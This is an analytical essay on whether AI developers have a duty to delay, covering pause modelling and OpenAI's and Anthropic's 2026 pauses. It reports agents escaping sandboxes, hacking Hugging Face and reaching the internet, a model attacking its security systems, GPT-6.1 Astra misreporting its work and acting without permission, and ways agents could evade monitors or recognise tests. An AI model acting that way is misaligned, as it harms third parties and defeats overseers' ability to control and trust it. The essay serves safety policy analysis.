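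If the government could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a milder plan would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then keep serving some customers. This plan would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, though still about half of the value over two years, and the risk would be 8%. None of these losses include the deaths of people waiting for better medicine, which are central to Bostrom's model.

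### How far to trust the numbers

The scenario's figures are judgments. The AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of the safety problem, then offered the 18 months and the 75% risk "for the sake of example". It also guessed that outside risk assessment could lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treats outside assessment as if it were a one-year pause at the start, and calculates that a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger for the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. A productivity of 0.57 is therefore 0.57 times a figure derived from guesses. The ceiling isn't an independent standard of safety either, since he set it at the level where a simple rule for obeying it would use up exactly the year available.

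Some of the results hold up when the guesses change. If the risk at full speed were 5% or 25% instead of 75%, the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 would stay the same, provided the government tightened the ceiling to match. If full-speed development took 36 months, the limits would fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the plan would give up 43% of five-year services.

The plan is much more fragile if safety methods stop working as models improve. If half of the knowledge lost its value between the start and end of the scenario, research would have to be about 1.07 times as productive as assumed, so the plan would fail even if the original guess were right. Nobody knows how well methods that work on today's models will work on far stronger ones, and this seems the most serious doubt about learning early.

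Gan's model includes a fixed 12-month allowance but not the rival itself. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and extends it to about a year because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that an American halt would slow them too. A fixed allowance also ignores how competitors respond to each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide their resources between speed and safety. In that model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed.

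Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and he says he checked all of its output. Anyone can check the 0.57 figure with a pocket calculator. The risk and service figures depend on the code, and it would be better if someone reproduced them without Claude's help.

### A year used well and a year wasted

Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options, along with a pause in which the company moves its development computing into safety research. Each option uses a year of delay. The table shows how many percentage points each option takes off the 75% risk, in the main scenario and across ten sets of assumptions about safety research. A minus sign means the risk rises.

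| Rule | Main scenario | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 59 | 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with development computing moved to safety | 55 | 21 to 68 |
| Pause, with all computing serving customers | 12 | 6 to 17 |
| Monthly ceiling | 10 | −24 to 74 |
| Only older models may help with research | 7 | −12 to 36 |

The two pauses are the same length, but one lowers the risk more than four times as much as the other. A company that spends the pause serving customers learns about safety at only half the usual rate, mostly by watching the models it has already released. Its computing power keeps growing during the pause, which lets it make up much of the lost time afterward, so a 12-month pause at the start delays the final model by only about five months.

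The ceiling does badly because the simplest way to obey it is to go at full speed until the danger reaches the limit, in month 13, and then stay there for more than a year. The total risk is then almost 65%, compared with 2% for learn-then-replay, which obeys the same ceiling. A monthly limit is therefore a poor guide to the total danger, and a company could truthfully report that it had never exceeded the limit while running a very large risk.

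If safety research is less productive than assumed, the ceiling can raise the total risk. At half the assumed productivity, the simple rule delays the project by 25 months and raises the total risk from 75% to about 82%, because the company spends so long near the ceiling. This assumes the risk at full speed stays at 75%. If weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, the rule lowers the risk from about 94% to 88%, but the delay grows to 33 months and exceeds the deadline by even more.

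If safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the very start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points. The first model isn't very dangerous to keep in use, and the company later gets through the more dangerous stages faster because it has more computing power. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. Slowing down also raises it, by about 5 points with the minimum shares and about 17 with the restriction to older models.

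That benefit from an early pause depends on the assumption that hurrying doesn't make a step more dangerous. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner point out, in a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth adds danger if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. This seems likely for self-improving AI, since each faster round leaves less time to check a model. If so, rushing to catch up after a pause could cancel its benefit, but slowing down would make the steps themselves safer, even without separate safety research.

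The same two economists argue more generally, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), that halting technological progress is not necessarily safe. If risky technology already exists, progress can reduce the danger by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may be high. Their argument is about technology as a whole, so it is weak evidence about any particular AI project, but it does count against a delay that leaves dangerous models running while nobody works on protection.

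### Early or late

The AI Futures Project argues that time is most useful late in the process, when the danger is greatest and more capable models can help with safety research. Bostrom advises hurrying first and pausing later for a similar reason. In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, pausing immediately is best.

Gan compares the danger that a month of learning would remove from the rest of development with the danger of keeping the current AI system in use for that month. Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy a superintelligent system makes the same kind of comparison, but there, as in the impersonal version of Bostrom's rule, the danger from waiting comes from other threats. In Gan's model it comes from the developer's own system, so it grows as the system improves. With research at its usual level, a pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. By then, new knowledge can reduce little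 of the danger ahead because little remains, and the system in use is already very dangerous.

If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge loses its value, the best time to begin a one-year pause is month 9.2. The risk is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for an immediate pause. A larger rise in productivity would presumably make waiting to pause more attractive.

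A late pause is also easier to miss. In the scenario, AI passes through the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in that period. A developer planning to pause late would have to recognise the right moment within weeks and then act on it. Pausing too early is usually a smaller mistake than pausing too late. The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is smaller than it looks, because the group is confident that serious restrictions should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which is month zero in the scenario.

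### The duty to use the time

People who lose treatments because of a delay can fairly ask for a justification, and the best one is that the delay makes catastrophe less likely. A company that stops training and just sells more of its existing model can hardly claim this, since most of the benefit of a pause comes from the safety work done during it. So if developers have a duty to delay, they also have a duty to use the time for safety work.

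Outsiders need a way to check that companies do the required safety research. Inspectors can see how much computing a company uses, but they can't easily tell research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the code and results of their required safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing to improve its products would then be sharing the improvements with its competitors. But it might keep its best methods out of the safety work to protect them, which would make the research less relevant. Some overlap between safety and capability research seems tolerable, at least during a pause. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety computing also advances capability, a pause devoted to safety lowers the risk by 49 points, down from 55.

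Developers also have a duty to find out whether safety research helps. Evidence that its productivity is at least 0.69 would let a government make both promises, and evidence that it is as high as assumed would cut the five-year loss from 13% to about 4%. Developers can't measure productivity by counting catastrophes, but they could record how often a model misbehaves before and after a given amount of safety work, then check whether the same methods work on the next, stronger model. Recorded misbehaviour might fall only because the model had become better at hiding it, so people outside the company should run some of the tests.

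The schedule should be able to change in response to what safety researchers find. In Gan's model, the government commits to a plan once, and every plan ends with the final system. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and that can't scale it back down. They show that the regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by capping how fast the company may scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Their model also counts the value of getting bad news while there is still time to stop, which Gan's leaves out.

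Early in the scenario, keeping the first model in use carries a danger of only about 0.2% a month, so spending some months finding out whether safety research works adds fairly little risk. A developer could therefore have a duty to delay even though the research may not work. If it turns out to make no difference, more waiting of the same kind would be pointless. Bostrom's rule would then usually favour launching at once, but a developer who must also justify the risk to the people exposed to it would have to find a better method or give up the project.

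## OpenAI, July to November 2026: pausing after models caused harm

OpenAI began delaying its work in the summer of 2026 after its models caused harm, whereas the government in Gan's scenario plans a delay before anything has gone wrong. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They also got into four other services, which Fortune (2026) did not name. Nobody had asked these companies whether they wanted to be part of a test. Over the following months, OpenAI postponed training runs, internal use of its models and one release, citing particular evidence each time.

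### The summer pauses

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes how staff then reviewed this work piece by piece and restarted whatever could safely run under new controls.

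The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its research environments better, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. It then continued with smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Pauses that shift resources in this way do well in Gan's comparison.

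A separate reason for caution emerged on August 7. Internal tests suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls this the Critical level of cyber capability. The company's rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, require safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company never plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the July break-in, so OpenAI acted here only on evidence of the model's capabilities.

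OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, paused for longer because it wanted more evidence from smaller runs about how its models behaved, and stricter requirements for the training environment. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1 it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

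Part of its evidence came from a test based on the events of July. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards switched off, while Astra never tried.

### Eleven days in September

On September 20, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI as admitting that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause to different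 incidents, but OpenAI's own report gives the September 20 escape as the reason.

This pause went further than the one in the summer. A model that can't use tools can't run experiments or edit code, so OpenAI had also stopped its strongest models from doing much of the research on their successors. Only delaying a release lets that research continue.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own systems again to look for others. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from their restricted environments and found several previously unknown ways out, which OpenAI then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 with internet access barred. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days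 from the day of the incident, but the wider pause began somewhat later. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised what it did.

In a statement printed by The Tribune at the end of the pause, OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Agents might still have ways to get online that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The finding may be enough to resume work under supervision, but it doesn't show that the models can't get out.

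### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview, and thezvi reprints her answers in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI set no condition for releasing this version later, though it hopes to train future models from the same base.

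Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If he is right, the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI accepts a duty to delay, since any company has commercial reasons not to sell an assistant that lies about its work. Holding back the largest training run is better evidence, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in continuing it.

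The model's failure shows that one model's results guarantee little about the next. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date.

### Who decided it was safe to go on

OpenAI made each of these judgments itself. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It says the advisory group and the board committee "may" take part in these decisions, so their involvement seems optional in at least some cases.

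There are good reasons to involve someone else. On August 28 OpenAI decided that its new requirements were strict enough for its largest run, and by September 20 it knew that an assumption in one of its safety cases was false. This could have happened without carelessness, because people who design a protection tend to test it against the failures they have already imagined. The review at Los Alamos had the same problem.

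METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on October 22 that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review was also separate from the September pause, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was right to resume.

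### A duty that begins with evidence

OpenAI's conduct suggests a modest version of the duty to delay, in which a developer must stop when it has specific evidence that its systems are dangerous and may resume once it has dealt with that evidence.

People with very different views of AI can accept this duty. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% can agree with someone who puts it at 50% that agents which break into other companies need better containment. Engineers know what they have to repair and have some idea of when they have finished. This makes the delay less likely to go on forever, as Bostrom fears, or to be wasted, like the pauses that do poorly in Gan's model. The developer can also justify the delay more easily to people waiting for the benefits of AI, because it can explain what the time is for.

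One objection is that this duty begins too late. OpenAI improved its containment only after a break-in at Hugging Face, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Companies can usually recover from such intrusions, but if the first serious failure is a permanent loss of human control, nobody will be able to apply the lesson.

The protection this duty provides therefore depends on whether small failures come before large ones. Suppose that 80% of the ways to lose control would start with a visible incident that developers could still contain, and that they would contain 90% of those incidents. They would then avoid 72% of the danger, reducing an initial risk of 10% to 2.8%, but the remaining risk would still be more than 9,000 times Compton's supposed limit. The share of failures with a visible warning may also shrink as models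 get better at hiding what they do.

However, OpenAI began most of its delays without waiting for serious harm. A capability test led to the August restrictions on Astra, an escape with no reported damage led to the September pause, and internal tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. A duty to delay that begins with such evidence protects people much better than one that begins only after someone is harmed. But if tests of a dangerous model produce no alarming evidence, the developer may carry on.

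### Showing safety before a run continues

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

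Who has the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is with a new and more capable model. If the rule is to stop when someone shows danger, the run continues after an inconclusive result, and outsiders who suspect a problem have to demonstrate it without access to the model. If the company must show safety first, the same result stops the run, and the company has to find better evidence. The second rule seems fairer, because the company has the model and the records and stands to profit from going on.

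OpenAI had already adopted this principle on a small scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has confirmed a breach.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how the September proposal would work. After the training team wrote its safety case, another team member would look for weaknesses in it and write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, to which the training team would have to respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermined the case, OpenAI would pause all affected training. It would also publish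 its findings about serious incidents.

If each of the three reviewers could approve a run alone, the most optimistic one would decide for everyone. Because each has a veto instead, a run goes ahead only if the most worried of them is satisfied. But all three work for the company, and their opinions probably depend on much of the same information. Thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power.

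Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Thezvi thinks the request conflates several complaints, and others doubt that it would survive a free-speech challenge. The request's basic idea, that someone outside the company should decide whether the safeguards are adequate, is more sensible than the rest of the lawsuit.

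OpenAI acknowledges that the proposal has limits. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that it covers reinforcement learning but not internal use or release, although the November post includes reviews for those stages too. OpenAI also treats full safety cases as a goal it hasn't reached. It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because AI systems develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. OpenAI is stricter about fully autonomous self-improvement, which it says developers should not pursue "unless and until it can be done safely", but partial self-improvement continues in the meantime.

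### What a safety case can establish

A safety case can't prove that nothing will go wrong. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, and that developers should aim for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. That limit would have to cover all the runs together, because the risks from separate runs add up. Häggström gave the same warning about releases.

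Test results are an important part of the argument, but they are hard to interpret if a model can recognise a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and it then passes 100 tests. If it can't distinguish tests from reality, a dangerous model would almost certainly have failed at least one, so the chance that it is dangerous falls below 1 in 100,000. But if it recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, a dangerous model would still have about a 90% chance of passing all 100, so the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 18%.

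Astra's perfect score in the tests based on the July break-in is good evidence of how it behaves in similar situations. How far that evidence applies to real use depends on whether Astra could tell it was being tested, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't answer that.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should address the problem by tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested and setting a level at which this blocks the run. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave such reasoning out while still behaving badly, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

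Another approach is to argue that a model couldn't do serious damage even if it tried. OpenAI relies on this argument more during training, when it knows least about the model's behaviour. The argument can hold even if the model behaves dishonestly in tests, but only if the barriers around it work, so OpenAI uses several layers of protection. If each of three layers missed 1 dangerous action in 100, and their failures were unrelated, only 1 in a million would get past all three. But if a single weakness defeated all three in 1 case in 1,000, the overall failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000. A model skilled enough to get through one barrier may well get through the next. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and similar models may miss the same problems.

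Thezvi worries that a safety case covers only the dangers its authors thought to list, and he doesn't think OpenAI's full list would be an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a barrier stops it. That seems right, because the attempt is evidence about the model and the barrier may not hold next time.

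A flawed safety case can still be useful because the developer has had to write down the assumptions behind it. OpenAI's case in September depended on the model being kept off the internet. When this assumption proved false, the company had a reason to stop at once, without first establishing how much harm could follow. In terms of the formula from Ord and colleagues, OpenAI had discovered that its argument was flawed before the flaw led to disaster.

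### What the pauses cost

In August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring models added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. Unlike the delay from a pause, this extra computing is needed for as long as the models run. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation into the July break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The extra checks on Astra also sometimes interrupt users' legitimate work, including efforts to fix security flaws.

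But research across the company doesn't seem to have slowed much. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The largest training run was on hold at the time. The figure doesn't show how large or useful the experiments were, but it suggests that the summer pause was narrower than the headlines implied. That weakens both the complaint that the pause was too expensive and the claim that OpenAI had slowed down overall.

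The more serious complaint is that slowing down would let China pull ahead. President Trump has made this argument, and it applies to OpenAI's pauses as much as to any others. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies lead by four to eight months. The summer and September pauses add up to about 25 days, or between a tenth and a fifth of that lead. A delay of this length seems acceptable once, but it would not be if every new model needed similar pauses and nobody else stopped.

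OpenAI likewise describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and warns that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of one of its later posts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits for all developers. Thezvi thought that the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic clearly ahead, and suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next large models until a rival caught up. If rivals did this, each company's pause would let the next company lose less ground by pausing.

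One could also argue that the summer pause was unnecessary because OpenAI needed only to apply its existing product safeguards to its research. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the July break-in. The September pause is evidence against this argument, because even after weeks of improvements, OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that nobody had known about.

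A broader objection is that research normally causes some damage. Thezvi partly agrees, and would accept some interference with other people's systems if OpenAI could easily afford the damage and paid for it. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, replies that a company may train its models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with anyone else, and that the difficulty of doing so is the company's problem. Heelan's rule is too strict for minor accidents, since few industries could meet it. But thezvi's allowance covers only limited damage, and he says the situation may be very different if the damage could be catastrophic.

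## Anthropic, 2023 to November 2026: a promise to pause, its withdrawal and a six-week delay

Unlike OpenAI, which decided when to pause as the evidence came in, Anthropic had tried to decide in advance. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it changed that promise so that it could avoid keeping it. That autumn it still postponed training its next model, though by its own account nothing had gone wrong.

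### The promise and the way out

Anthropic made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy assigns models to safety levels, an idea borrowed from the rules American laboratories follow for handling dangerous germs. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a level 2 model as one that might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make one. If Anthropic had a level 3 model and couldn't put the extra safeguards in place at once, it had to find a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

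In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release by almost a week for tests, which showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared. He later called the decision painful. The delay was a small sacrifice, and nobody knows what he would have done if the tests had gone badly, but the company did put the warning ahead of its schedule.

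In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The promise now applies only when Anthropic has the least to lose by pausing. But a pause would probably be most useful in a close race, because every company then has less time to check its models.

The change is partly defensible, because a company that would in fact keep training with a rival close behind misleads people by promising to pause. But employees, customers and lawmakers may have relied on the earlier promise, and it gives them little protection if the company can rewrite it once it becomes hard to keep.

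### Two essays on pacing

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

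He said companies would keep training models under pacing but take longer to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because people could have learned so little from the models of that time, as if they were studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This agrees with Gan's result that a pause is worth little unless developers use it for safety research.

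In the September essay, the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing principles for a law and describing measures that Anthropic had already taken. The table lists the main delays.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
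| Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Smaller-scale research |
| Using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training ends, as a trial | Safety, security and alignment research |
| General release of new frontier models | Until the company gets better at detecting misuse | Sales of models already released |

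*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage about pretraining. Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted more time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. He adds that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, caused the delay. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

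According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over several months and was moving more than a hundred others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few employees can access. It is also revising training data and tasks that may teach its models bad behaviour.

### What a waiting period buys

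Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out that the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted for itself is much shorter. Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

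Neither wait would come close to giving people the extra year or two he hoped for in September. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might develop. Waiting 60 days with each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers go on working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's assumed speed of progress, which is largely guesswork.

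A waiting period could still be worthwhile, because it gives people time to examine a model before it helps to build another, but two weeks may not be enough. annawang (2026) notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that some problems are hard to find in a short test, including those that arise when many agents work together or a task takes a long time. This is a serious gap in short tests, because the Hugging Face break-in involved many agents acting together.

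### The race argument

Although Amodei wants to slow down, he still considers stopping both impossible and undesirable. He gives three reasons. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits will be great, and he believes that people can build it safely. The reason about rivals belongs to an older pattern of reasoning, which had also brought Rotblat to Los Alamos. Spelled out, the race argument has four premises:

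1. Others will build the dangerous system whatever we do.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. By staying at the front, we can reduce the risk from everyone's systems.
4. If we stopped alone, little would change.

Google's releases in the autumn of 2026 are weak evidence for the claim that others will go on regardless of a rival's delay, because a company decides to train a model well before it releases it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was holding back. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had already spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google's next few training runs will be better evidence of how it responds to a rival's delay.

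The claim also leaves out when the others would get there. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, so a halt by the leaders would also slow the companies behind them, as the AI Futures Project expects in China's case. The size of the slowdown depends on how far ahead the leaders are. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks others will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google says the last of its four models ranks first on an index of coding agents.

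Each company that says nobody else will stop also gives its rivals a reason to keep going, which helps make the prediction true. In January, thezvi complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had declared outright that others would go ahead regardless, and had thereby ruled out attempting much.

The evidence that Anthropic's rivals are less careful is mixed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins that companies disclosed between July and September 2026, in which models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found its three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its three only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic therefore looks somewhat more open about its failures, but not clearly better at preventing them. OpenAI also halted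 far more of its work in September than Anthropic did in November. Some companies may be less careful than their rivals, but believing this about all its rivals suits a company too well for its own judgment to be enough.

Amodei argues that a leader can make everyone safer through what he calls the "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, but in at least one public case a rival followed Anthropic's lead. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic did.

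This doesn't show that Anthropic has to be at the front. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that the mechanism works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a leader draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad bargain because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are still far from adequate. The need to study powerful models doesn't show that Anthropic has to lead either. Amodei calls the current models an almost endless source of insight, and Anthropic would still have them if it never trained the next.

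The claim that stopping alone would change little is also hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they might also copy a delay, and if they wouldn't, Anthropic's example is weaker than Amodei believes. Both claims can be true only if companies imitate safety practices that require little sacrifice and ignore those that require a lot. That is plausible, but it would mean that the Race to the Top fails where the danger is greatest, because slowing down is one of the precautions that require the most sacrifice.

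### When the argument justifies going on

Suppose either a careful company or a careless rival will be the first to build a system capable of escaping human control. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company is first and 20% if the rival is. If they are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 15%. If the careful company stops, the rival will certainly be first and the risk rises to 20%, so on these figures the careful company makes the world safer by continuing.

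Fairly small changes to the assumptions would reverse this. If competition makes both companies hurry enough to raise each one's risk by more than a third, the overall risk goes above 20% and the careful company should stop. It should also stop if the chance that the rival would follow is more than one in three, assuming a joint pause would cut the risk to 5%.

A short delay is easier to defend than stopping. Suppose a six-week delay reduces the careful company's chance of being first from 50% to 45%. The delay still lowers the overall risk if the company uses the time to cut its own risk from 10% to below about 8.9%. Someone could therefore accept all four premises and still support a delay like Anthropic's.

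But the same reasoning applies however dangerous the project is. If the careful company's risk were 60% and the rival's 70%, continuing would reduce the overall risk from 70% to 65%. The argument would then justify a project that was more likely than not to end in catastrophe. The company would only have to be slightly more careful than its rival. Every company can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, so all of them may continue even if each would prefer that they all stopped.

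The argument also considers only outcomes. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will do the work. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought that this left out George's special responsibility for his own actions. AI differs from weapons research because it may also do enormous good, but a developer whose system kills people is still responsible for their deaths, even if a rival's system would have killed them a year later.

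A developer has to name a level of risk at which it would stop even if everyone else went on, or the argument could justify anything. Amodei comes close when he writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely. But he doesn't set a level or describe the evidence that would change his mind. Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't. The second doubt is harder for Anthropic to dismiss because Favaro and Clark warned in the company's own June essay that developers might be unable to tell.

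Thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei thinks it would, rivals are the only obstacle, and Anthropic should work hard to get them to agree. If he thinks it wouldn't, the race argument is not his main reason for continuing. He would then be relying on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that Anthropic can build it safely, and he would have to defend that confidence in much more detail.

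### Can outsiders check the delay?

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It is also unclear how outsiders could check that the 14-day rule was followed. Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge whether a piece of research is about safety or capability, but he doesn't say that anyone will record which jobs used the new model.

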